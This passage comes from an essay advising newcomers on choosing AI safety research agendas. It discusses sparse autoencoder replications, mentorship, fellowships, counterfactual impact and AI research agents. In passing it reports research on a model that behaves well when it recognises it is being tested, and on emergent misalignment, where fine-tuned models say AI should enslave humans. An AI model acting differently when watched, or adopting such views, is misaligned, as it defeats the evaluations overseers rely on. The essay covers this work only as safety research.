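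After these results, Google DeepMind's team deprioritized fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. They recommended studying why SAEs fail at practical tasks instead of making small improvements to how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations.

In December 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which draws general advice from this experience. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs but felt it had learned little about whether they would lead to interpretable representations, because it had mainly measured reconstruction and sparsity. It now recommends starting with a safety problem, choosing a "proxy task" (a measurable task on today's models that should show progress on the problem), and then trying the simplest methods first.

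Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0% for misbehaviour on existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations that correlated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better at this than the simpler method.

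Suppose a quarter of the 75 researchers on an agenda were doing work that made sense only if SAEs would beat simpler methods. By a rough calculation with the probabilities used at the start, checking this a year earlier might have saved about 7.5 researcher-years. The one-quarter share is invented, and some of the work would have been useful anyway, but a few people could have run a decent probing study in far less time than that.

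The new approach has critics too. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that demanding a route to impact steers people away from curiosity-driven work, which has often led to major discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability research requires more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals but has to beat them on the same tasks. Research may then survive for improving scores rather than for leading to understanding.

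Both criticisms apply more strongly to a whole field than to one newcomer. A field that dropped every method the first time a baseline outperformed it would lose some good ones, and the team agrees that some researchers should continue with basic science. But a newcomer who has no evidence that her method can do anything that simpler methods can't will struggle to tell whether she is making progress.

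### SAEs in 2026

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the strongest defence of SAEs in *Position*, and they accept most of the negative results. They distinguish between acting on a concept that researchers have already chosen and discovering one that researchers didn't know to look for. Detecting harmful intent is the first kind of task, and there are good alternatives to SAEs for it because researchers can collect examples of what they want to detect. Finding which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline is the second kind. An SAE can supply a long list of candidate concepts, which an ordinary classifier doesn't.

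Even critics of SAEs largely agree that they are useful for discovery. Google DeepMind's team still considers them a powerful tool for this, and its own experience with the question marks is an example. But the claim needs the same scrutiny as the earlier ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find several problems in datasets, then found the same problems with simpler methods. Two training runs also produce different features, which complicates any use of SAEs for discovery. A newcomer could run several SAEs and a few simpler methods on the same discovery task and count the useful concepts that only the SAEs found.

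The results on known concepts are also in dispute. According to Peng and colleagues, an earlier comparison called AxBench found that asking a model to mention a concept, or training it to do so, worked better than changing an SAE feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues instead that SAEs can beat simple baselines at this. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection.

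Many people kept working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites other papers from this year, including one that applies SAEs to speech recognition. Some of these researchers may have good reasons to continue, and others may have been finishing projects they had already started. A check doesn't prevent all later work that builds on a doubtful finding, so the figures in the table above are upper limits.

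The SAE case gives reasons both for and against joining a crowded agenda. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it is much easier to make a large difference by studying reasoning models, which few people had examined, than by studying SAEs. But the people who produced the most useful evidence about SAEs in early 2025 were working within the crowded SAE agenda, using its software and public models.

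### A finding that follow-up work strengthened

Checks can also support a finding and make it more precise. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behaviour to unrelated tasks. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

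The finding might have been specific to insecure code or to one large commercial model. Rerunning the experiment on GPT-4o would have shown whether the original numbers were a fluke, but not whether the effect was general. Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They found the effect in three families of open models, including a model with only half a billion parameters, and up to 40% of answers were misaligned. Their models also gave coherent answers 99% of the time, whereas an earlier open model had often produced nonsense.

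Researchers at OpenAI then used an SAE to compare a model's activations before and after the harmful training. They found a feature connected with toxic characters that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. This is a good example of discovery with an SAE, because nobody had to know in advance that the feature existed. The researchers also found that training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model.

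The follow-ups gave other researchers more confidence that the problem was real and a cheaper way to study it. In the calculation at the start, confirming the finding saved nothing because everyone was going to build on it anyway. But a check can be very valuable if people are waiting for confirmation, or if it lets them work with a small open model.

The kind of check also affects what a failure means. If an exact repetition fails, the original result is in doubt. If the effect doesn't appear in a new model, the finding may still hold in the old one, or the new experiment may have been badly designed. A newcomer who wants to test a finding on a new model should first reproduce it in the original setting, where possible, so she can tell these explanations apart.

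### Credit for checking

The SAE papers suggest that replication earns more credit than newcomers are often told, at least when it finds a problem. Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative results at ICML 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, and ICML's website for 2026 lists *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The forum LessWrong gave the Google DeepMind report a special recommendation, partly because it reported negative results.

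These examples are a biased sample, since unsuccessful papers are much harder to find. All three teams also did more than repeat an experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues built a large set of tasks and a fair way to choose between methods, and Korznikov and colleagues provided random baselines that anyone proposing a new SAE can use. The Google DeepMind report came from well-known researchers who had helped make SAEs popular. A newcomer who reruns one experiment and gets the same result shouldn't expect a conference paper.

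Some journals have tried to improve the rewards for checking results. Since 2018, PLOS Biology has considered papers that confirm or extend a result published up to six months earlier. This policy mainly helps teams that were already working on the same question, like the structural biologists described above who lost their races. Six months is rarely enough for someone to read a surprising result in biology, decide to check it and finish the experiments. In machine learning, where an experiment may take only days, a similar rule would also help people who start after reading the paper.

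A newcomer can reduce the risk to her career by making the check part of a larger project. If she needs a published method for her own work, she can first reproduce it, compare it with the strongest baseline she can find, and publish the comparison even if the rest of the project fails. She should also release the code and test data, since other people can use them whatever the result.

### If AI agents make replication cheap

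AI agents may soon rerun experiments so cheaply that nobody needs to do it as a job. Repeating an experiment can already take little computing. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single processor. Most of the remaining work in an exact repetition is getting someone else's code to run. A newcomer who spends a year only repeating experiments exactly will probably have little effect.

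More findings would be worth checking if each check took less of researchers' time. Using the probabilities above and ignoring the risk of dropping a true finding, a check that takes half a researcher-year is worthwhile only if at least 1.25 researcher-years of work depend on the result. If an agent cut the time researchers spend on the check to a twentieth, about three weeks of dependent work would be enough. Someone would still have to decide what a failure meant, and that could become the new bottleneck.

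The SAE studies suggest which parts will be hardest to hand over to AI agents. Kantamneni and colleagues used language models to describe SAE features and rank how relevant they were to a task, which saved a lot of reading. But an agent told to reproduce the team's early results would probably have confirmed that SAEs looked promising, because the problem was what the team had compared them with. Rerunning the experiments also could not have settled the dispute with Marks, which was about whether probing was a fair test at all.

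A newcomer who wants to check results should look for an assumption that many current projects share and that nobody has tested against a serious alternative. She can ask several researchers which projects they would drop if the assumption were false. If they name projects that are about to start, she has a reason to test it soon, even if a hundred people already work on the agenda.

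## Mentorship and feedback for newcomers

Deciding which assumption to test, or when to give up on a project, takes judgement that most newcomers don't have yet. They usually learn it from experienced researchers, and a crowded agenda has more of them. A newcomer who would add little to a crowded agenda this year may still be right to start there if what she learns makes her later work much better.

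The benefit of mentorship and feedback is learning value, which is what a year of work adds to a person's later research, apart from that year's results. Suppose a newcomer could spend a year working alone on a neglected question and produce results worth 1 unit, or spend it in a crowded agenda with a good supervisor and produce 0.3 units. She would then produce 2 units a year if she had worked alone, or 2.3 if she had been supervised. Over the next five years, the better training would add 1.5 units. Adding the first year's 0.3 gives the crowded agenda 1.8 units, compared with 1 for working alone. If she left research after two of those years, the training would add only 0.6 units, and working alone would be slightly better.

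### Learning from questions that others have answered

Neel Nanda, who has supervised many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, sorts research skills by how quickly beginners find out whether they have done well. They find out within hours when writing and debugging an experiment, but it takes weeks when deciding whether to abandon a project and months when coming up with research ideas. Nanda therefore recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before starting anything longer.

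He tells newcomers not to worry about novelty in these first projects. Beginners can't yet tell a good question from a bad one, so they should take one from a published paper and repeat and extend that work. For example, researchers have found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request, and a beginner could look for the same direction in another model.

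Crowding does no harm when a newcomer repeats an experiment in order to learn. If ten people have already run it, an eleventh run adds almost nothing to the agenda's results, but the newcomer learns as much as they did. She may learn more, because she can compare her results with theirs and track down her mistakes. In a tiny agenda where nobody has published anything similar, she could easily mistake a bug for a discovery.

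She can get this kind of learning without staying in the agenda for long. On Nanda's schedule, the basics and the throwaway projects take about two months. Interpretability is a good place to spend them because it has thorough coding tutorials and many of its experiments run on modest hardware. She could then use those skills in a less crowded agenda. Nanda also finds that language models make good tutors for beginners, which should make it easier to start in an agenda that has no tutorials. Staying longer in a crowded agenda makes more sense if she needs the people working on it.

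### What a supervisor adds

A good supervisor gives a beginner a question of the right size, points her to earlier work, finds errors in her results and tells her when to stop. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a single weekly meeting made to the people he supervised.

In 2025, MATS asked its former fellows what the programme had done for them. Better research or technical skills got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a reference from a mentor 21. People could evidently give several answers, and those who replied were probably the more successful ones. The last three answers together got more than twice as many mentions as skills, and they mostly describe help with finding a job. A stronger résumé may get a newcomer hired without improving her research, so she should count it separately from the value of what she learns.

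Evidence from other sciences suggests that early contact with leading researchers has lasting effects. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) examines researchers in four disciplines who, in their first three years, wrote a paper with one of the most cited 5% of scientists in their discipline. It matches each with someone who had a similar early record but no such coauthor. Those with a top coauthor kept an advantage for the rest of their careers and were more likely to become top scientists themselves. People from less prestigious institutions gained the most.

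Matching people on their early records can't rule out that top scientists noticed promise the records didn't show. The study also measures success mainly by citations, which a famous coauthor can attract whether or not she teaches anyone. The results support looking for a strong supervisor early, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from learning.

### What employers look for

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations need. The main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend turn down people who would need much help, preferring researchers who can work independently from the start.

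Hiring mistakes are serious when supervisors are scarce, so employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

In a populated agenda, more of the people whose judgement employers trust can therefore see a newcomer's work, and some of them may work with her. A good paper may not give her this advantage elsewhere. A supervisor from an unrelated field might teach her just as much but be less able to help her find a job.

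The interviews also support joining an established agenda in the short run. MATS calls people who run experiments quickly on existing agendas "Iterators" and people who start new agendas "Connectors". Organisations mainly want Iterators now, but most of the technical organisations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine experiments. Someone who starts training now may be looking for a permanent job when that happens.

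This is a synthesis of one interviewer's impressions and does not count how many people held each view. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it runs a programme that provides the references it found so important. The interviewees described whom they would hire, not whom the field needs. MATS itself suggests that training people to set new agendas may be more valuable than training people to join existing ones.

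The forecast is less reliable than the account of present hiring. MATS reported similar interviews in 2024 in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues), which found that predictions about future needs differed. MATS has not formally checked how that report held up. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, gave a different forecast around January 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He expected managers to be the most wanted group within a year or two. Under both forecasts, though, running routine experiments will become a less valuable skill.

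Job advertisements fit the claim that employers want experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and includes jobs outside research, and many organisations fill posts without advertising them.

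### Getting a place on a fellowship

Fellowships are the usual way to get both supervision and a trusted reference, but most applicants don't get in. According to the spring 2026 hiring survey, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure based on research its author had not yet published. MATS accepts slightly more, with 126 offers from 2,203 applications (5.7%) for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. This is one of a set of unsigned analyses whose written summaries sometimes differ from their tables, so the figures here come from the tables.

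MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that about a quarter of those applicants had applied before. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes its writer spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including two tests, without getting an offer.

A newcomer who applies to ten fellowships, with a 3% chance at each, has about a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. But a weakness that puts off one programme will often put off others, so a typical applicant's chance is probably lower.

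A rejection is fairly weak evidence of how good a researcher an applicant would be. In three cohorts, information in fellows' applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings, according to MATS (2026). A coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors later rated them. These comparisons cover only accepted applicants, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

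People who get into a fellowship usually stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni do, and the data behind *Where do AI safety fellows go?* suggests a similar share among more than 600 people from several fellowships. That data includes only those who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total. MATS also says that around 10% of its 446 alumni have helped found a start-up in the field.

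The early months can be harder than these figures suggest. When MATS followed up one group of 2024 fellows within five months of the end of their extended programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but more than half of those were doing independent research. Only 6% of the group had joined a technical safety organisation, and 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding.

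A high success rate also doesn't show how much the fellowship taught people. yams and colleagues acknowledge that MATS finds it more reliable to choose applicants who are already 90% of the way there than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

### Applicants per mentor

A popular agenda attracts applicants as well as mentors, so a newcomer should compare her chances of being supervised. MATS divides its places into streams, each run by one mentor or a small group. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives the number of late-stage applicants in each area for summer 2026. An applicant counts as ranked if at least one stream listed her as a preferred candidate.

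| Area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had over 50% more applicants per stream than control and oversight, and a smaller share of them were ranked. Many people applied in more than one area, and the table leaves out Nanda's interpretability stream, which selects its fellows separately. Even so, the table doesn't support the idea that a newcomer will find a supervisor more easily in the agenda with the most researchers. Arb Research estimates that reverse engineering alone has at least twice as many people as control.

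Her own strengths matter too. Among applicants with complete scores, mathematics best predicted who got ranked in interpretability, while software engineering and soft skills were the best predictors in control and oversight. Someone with a strong engineering background and weak mathematics may have a better chance in control than the table suggests.

The number of mentors also depends on what programmes decide to pay for. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". For the following winter, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS had only about 80 places. Some of the applicants may not have been good enough mentors, but the gap complicates the claim that supervisors are the main bottleneck, at least for fellowships.

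Competition for jobs is likely to grow faster than competition for mentors. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS and to be a mentor were both growing by roughly 50% a year, while the field was growing by about 25%. If those rates continued for two years, there would be about 44% more applicants per job.

Hours of supervision matter more than the number of mentors. Kidd said that some managers at AI companies had 10 to 20 people reporting to them. A manager who splits nine hours a week among 18 people gives each of them half an hour. A less famous researcher who sets aside two hours a week for one person gives that person four times as much. Fellowships may offer more time per person than companies, since MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, but nobody seems to publish figures on supervision hours. A newcomer therefore has to ask a mentor's current students how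 often they meet and whether the mentor looks closely at their results.

Nanda advises people to write to researchers who have time for them rather than to the best-known ones. A recent paper's first author is usually a better choice than its senior author, and asking for a short conversation works better than asking for a mentor. Large agendas have an advantage because they contain many people with a year or two of experience, who know enough to help a beginner and get fewer requests.

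Suppose a newcomer spends 22 hours on a fellowship application that has a 7% chance of getting her two hours of supervision a week for 12 weeks. On average, the application gets her 1.7 hours of supervision. An email that takes an hour to write and has a 20% chance of leading to six half-hour meetings gets her an average of 0.6 hours, about eight times as much per hour of work. These probabilities are invented, and a fellowship also provides money, colleagues and a reference. But she can send emails before any application opens, and the replies may help her improve her application.

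### When to start avoiding fads

Nanda's advice changes as projects get longer. Once a newcomer is spending weeks on a question and hopes to publish the answer, he wants her to avoid fads, by which he means work that was popular for a year or so before its limits became clear. He names three in interpretability:

- Studies of tiny models trained on artificial tasks, such as modular arithmetic, have shown that such models are sometimes understandable. Nanda doubts that more detailed findings about them will apply to real language models. His own early work was of this kind.
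- Researchers found many "circuits", sets of model components that together perform a task, by changing one component at a time. Nanda still thinks the techniques are worth learning, but finding a circuit often led nowhere, because the individual components had no clear meaning. A new paper now has to use the circuit to reveal something deeper.
- Incremental work on SAEs includes small improvements to their design and papers that simply try them on another task. Nanda thinks this made sense when SAEs might have transformed the field, and he coauthored some of it, but he believes that time has passed.

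He makes exceptions for SAE designs that address a basic flaw, such as Matryoshka SAEs, and for using SAEs to explore behaviour that nobody understands yet.

Newcomers are especially likely to follow a fad because they learn about a field from its older papers and from tutorials, which people write once a method is established. The teaching material that makes a crowded agenda easy to enter can therefore lead beginners to questions that experienced researchers are leaving.

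Nanda has worked on all three topics, so he has good evidence for these judgements. But he also helped lead his team away from SAEs and recruits people for the work he now prefers, so his advice is not independent of Google DeepMind's change of direction. The advice dates from September 2025, so a newcomer in late 2026 should check whether reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, are still as neglected as they were. He suggested looking beyond interpretability to control and to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, because both seemed more neglected.

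### Learning an agenda's assumptions

A newcomer can pick up a supervisor's mistakes along with the supervisor's judgement. Nanda recommends writing down what a mentor will say before each meeting, then comparing that with the actual answer. This is probably a quick way to learn both the judgement and the mistakes. Someone trained by an SAE enthusiast in early 2024 would have learned to predict which SAE projects enthusiasts liked.

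A newcomer may hesitate to disagree with a mentor whose reference she needs. It helps to have at least one regular adviser from outside the agenda, preferably someone who thinks it won't work. The best time to ask her mentor what result would change their mind is early on, when the question sounds like curiosity instead of criticism.

Kidd said that about 75% of MATS fellows extend their initial three months, usually by another six. The extra time lets people finish good work, but a newcomer can easily spend most of a year on a topic she accepted for one summer. Nanda suggests working in sprints of one or two weeks and switching projects after each sprint unless the current project is going very well. A newcomer who also reconsidered the whole agenda every six months would be less likely to stay with it out of habit.

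Changing direction has a downside, though, and research on other sciences suggests it can be large. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured how far millions of papers moved from their authors' earlier work by comparing the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited before. About 7.4% of the papers that stayed closest to earlier work became highly cited, reaching the top 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest.

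Researchers might change direction because their old work was going badly, which would make pivots look worse than they are. Hill, Yin and colleagues therefore also looked at researchers whom outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, had pushed or drawn into new areas, and still found a substantial penalty for pivoting.

The penalty for moving between alignment agendas is probably smaller, because the largest pivots in the study took people much further from what they knew. Someone who leaves SAE research for control will still use language models, write similar code and cite papers from many of the same conferences, so her move would be small by the study's measure. The study also measured citations, and a paper with few citations may still answer an important question.

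Suppose that moving to a new agenda halves a researcher's output for one year and has no effect after that. If an hour of work in the new agenda is worth 50% more, she is ahead by the end of the second year. If it is worth 20% more, she needs three years to break even. A newcomer who plans to train in a crowded agenda and then move should therefore choose one whose skills she will still need after she leaves. Former members can tell her which of those skills they still use.

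## What would happen if you did not join

A newcomer who gets a place in a crowded agenda has usually beaten other applicants. If one of them would have done nearly the same work, she adds less than the full value of her results. The counterfactual share is the part of that value that would not exist without her. It depends on how good the other applicants are and what they would do if they didn't get the place.

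### Taking a post from a runner-up

Suppose an organisation in a crowded agenda offers a researcher a post in which she would produce 1.0 unit of useful results a year. Elsewhere she would produce 0.8. The runner-up would produce 0.9 in the post and 0.5 elsewhere.

| Her choice | Her results | The runner-up's results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the post | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| She declines and the runner-up takes it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

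She is the better candidate and would do her best work in the post, but alignment gains more if she declines, because the post would raise her output by 0.2 and the runner-up's by 0.4.

If the employer would not hire any of the runners-up, the post stays empty when she declines. She then produces 1.0 by accepting and 0.8 by declining, and nobody else's work changes, so she should accept. Accepting gains 0.2 for alignment in this case and loses 0.2 if a runner-up would have filled the post, so she should accept when the chance that the post would stay empty is above 50%.

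Her counterfactual share in the post is 60% of the 1.0 she would produce there. If she takes it, the runner-up would produce 0.5 elsewhere, for a total of 1.5. Without her, the runner-up would take the post and produce 0.9. Comparing only their output in the post would put her share at 10%, because it leaves out the runner-up's work elsewhere. Her other option is still better, since it would add the full 0.8.

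In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero after subtracting what a replacement would have done, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It retracted that view in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), because employers often can't find anyone else suitable, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the person you displace can do good work somewhere else. The organisation apologised because the argument may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

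It still holds that people add less than their direct results suggest, but no longer says how much less. It also suggests that someone with good personal fit is probably not very replaceable. That is a reasonable guide, but in the example above the newcomer is the best candidate and should still decline.

80,000 Hours recommends that a candidate ask the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire her. An employer who wants her has a reason to flatter her, so she should ask about facts, such as how many finalists were good enough to hire and whether the organisation left its last vacancy unfilled.

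### Jobs, fellowships and self-directed work

Employers who are short of supervisors would often rather leave a post empty than hire someone who needs a lot of help, so if you decline an offer, there may well be no runner-up to take the job. But the employer keeps the money for the salary and can try again. If it hired someone like the runner-up above after six months, the first year's total would be 1.5 whether the first candidate accepted or declined.

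If a candidate turns down a fellowship place, someone else will nearly always take it. Applications are a weak guide to how fellows will perform, so the next person on the list might do just as well. But many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, and a place turned down there may stay empty. If the candidate accepts, the runner-up mostly loses a chance to learn. A candidate who already has a good supervisor would probably benefit less from the place than someone who doesn't.

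A person working on her own question doesn't take a job from anyone else. She is replaceable only if someone else would answer the same question. If there is a 49% chance that another group would answer it within six months, and the answer would be just as useful then, her counterfactual share of its value is 51%. She can still displace people indirectly, because her grant, or the two hours a week her mentor spends with her, could have gone to another beginner.

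### Comparative advantage

The runner-up in the example has a comparative advantage in the post, because she gives up less by taking it than the newcomer does. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains the idea with two people, Carlie and Dave. Carlie would produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would produce 1 and 4. If each role needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, because together they would produce 8 units, compared with 6 if they swapped. Dave should do research even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is a better researcher than he is.

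If two people are both best suited to outreach and there is room for both, they should both do it, and comparative advantage doesn't matter. Comparative advantage matters most when positions are limited or an agenda needs a mix of skills. If an agenda has ten people proposing methods and nobody maintaining its software, it may gain most from one of the ten becoming an engineer, even if she is slightly better at research.

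The result also depends on whether people respond to one another's choices. If Dave will do outreach whatever Carlie does, she should do research and produce 2, because a second person in outreach would add nothing. Similarly, a newcomer achieves nothing by turning down a post for a better-placed colleague who doesn't want it.

*Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues that people in effective altruism should put personal fit first, even if this means working on a cause they don't consider a top priority. Alignment researchers could make similar trades. Suppose an interpretability expert thinks control matters more, and a control engineer thinks interpretability does. If each stays where she is more productive, both may see more progress on the agenda they favour than if they swapped. But if only one of them stays, the agenda she favours gets neither researcher's work.

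*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* describes job candidates who misuse the idea. Someone may be the best in the world at optimising an obscure company database and still do more good as a mediocre graphic designer for a charity, if the charity badly needs one. The essay also objects that applicants rarely know who else is available, so it recommends that they apply and let the hiring manager compare candidates.

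This is good advice, but a manager who looks only at performance in the job would choose the newcomer over the runner-up (1.0 against 0.9) and get the worse total. The newcomer should therefore say in her application what she would do if she didn't get the job. 80,000 Hours suggests also asking what the other candidates would do if they were turned down. The better their alternatives, the more reason she has to accept.

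### Shapley values

When several people contribute to a result, their counterfactual contributions may not add up to it. Suppose two teams find the same flaw in a safety method. Each team's counterfactual contribution is zero if the other would have found the flaw anyway, but it is the whole result if finding the flaw took both teams.

Some people in effective altruism therefore prefer Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among those who produced it. A person's Shapley value is the average of what she adds when she joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. The values always add up to the total, and in both examples above each team gets half.

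Suppose three equally good applicants, who would otherwise be idle, compete for one post. Each applicant's simple counterfactual contribution is zero, because another would do the job equally well. Her Shapley value is the average of what she adds across the 24 possible orders in which the employer and the three applicants could join. She adds something only when the employer joins first and she joins second, which happens in 2 of those orders, so her Shapley value is one-twelfth of what the post produces. The employer's is three-quarters.

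The main argument for Shapley values is that they can prevent people from crowding into a joint project. Suppose twenty researchers can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100, or do separate work worth 10 each. A researcher who assumes that the other nineteen will join counts the whole 100 as her contribution, because the project would fail without her. If everyone reasons like this, they produce 100 instead of 200. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, which correctly favours separate work.

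But dividing the credit can also lead to bad choices. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) repeats a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A rescue mission will save 100 people if four rescuers all join, and nobody if any of them stays away. One of the four could instead save 50 people on her own. If she compared those 50 with her equal share of the credit for the mission, which is 25 lives, she would leave, and the 100 people would die. If the other three are going to join, she should clearly join too.

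The essay also considers a version in which each of the four could save fifty people alone. It argues that counterfactuals still give the right answer if she works out how the others would respond. If they would also go off on their own once she left, leaving saves 200 people instead of 100. This is sound advice for each rescuer, but four people who each expect the others to join may still all join. They can solve this by talking to one another, without a formula for credit.

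Using Shapley values can also lead to too much work. Suppose three teams could each put 2 units of effort into a question worth 8, and each has an independent 50% chance of answering it. The expected gain, after subtracting the effort, is 2 with one or two teams and 1 with all three. Each team's Shapley value is then one-third. If teams join whenever that value is positive, all three will join, although the third lowers the expected gain by 1. Defenders of Shapley values reply that a team should compare its one-third with what it could achieve elsewhere, not with zero. Some also accept that people who have already committed should count as fixed, so that the averaging covers only those still deciding.

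*Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) outlines a theorem that no way of attributing value is fully satisfactory, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting systems. A reader's comment on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* is more useful for a newcomer because it separates dividing credit from choosing an action. A funder who wants to reward everyone behind a shared tool may need shares that add up to 100%, but a newcomer deciding whether to take a post can just compare the totals of 1.5 and 1.7.

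### Judging personal fit

To make that comparison, she needs to know how productive she would be on each agenda. A short trial project in each is the most direct evidence, provided the projects are about equally hard and she gives each the same amount of time.

One project is weak evidence, because some questions turn out to be easier than they look. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variation in how fast newcomers finish a first project. If she finishes in half the usual time, a reasonable estimate is that she is about 1.4 times as productive as the others, not twice. If she did the same on three separate projects, the estimate would rise to about 1.7. She should be especially careful if she tries several agendas and picks her best result, since luck probably contributed to it.

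A mentor who has supervised many beginners can compare her with them. It is better to ask how many of the last ten people the mentor supervised had got further after the same number of weeks than to ask "Am I good at this?", which invites a polite answer. She could also ask for separate opinions on her research taste, speed, communication and independence, which are among the qualities employers told MATS they would like mentors to assess.

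How fast she improves matters more than where she starts. A software engineer will probably be ahead of a mathematician in the first week of a control project, but may not be after three months. She can measure her progress by doing a similar task a month later and comparing how long each took and how often she needed help. Independence takes longer to judge. Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision.

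Her own impression is less reliable, because she sees an unrepresentative sample of the people she would be competing with. Published papers show the projects that worked and leave out the months of failed work, so she may feel slow when she is typical. If she is the best in her university group, she may overestimate herself instead. She may also confuse enjoying a subject with being good at it.

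Even an accurate view of her own skills isn't enough to tell her where she would be most useful. A software engineer commenting on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* reported having little luck applying for engineering jobs in effective altruism but winning small prizes in writing contests. The commenter still felt stronger as an engineer, and may have been right. But effective altruism already has many good engineers, so writing may have been the more useful skill.

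### AI agents as the runner-up

In some agendas, an AI agent may now do the work if you don't join. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one with about half an hour of training and shared their results. Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance it closed, combined over three to five benchmarks.

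On all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved performance on a benchmark they had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all methods were equally good, noise alone would put the best of 150 about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, but the best of four human ideas only about one. The study also may not have included the strongest alignment researchers.

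Another experiment in the study matters more to a newcomer who hopes to contribute ideas. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference in the scores.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that has no score to improve. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in data. An agent worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, and researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

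The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets, and both spent less than half of their model budget. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it.

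Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the contrast between the studies probably comes largely from the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and these weaknesses may not last until a newcomer finishes her first project.

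### Agendas with measurable goals

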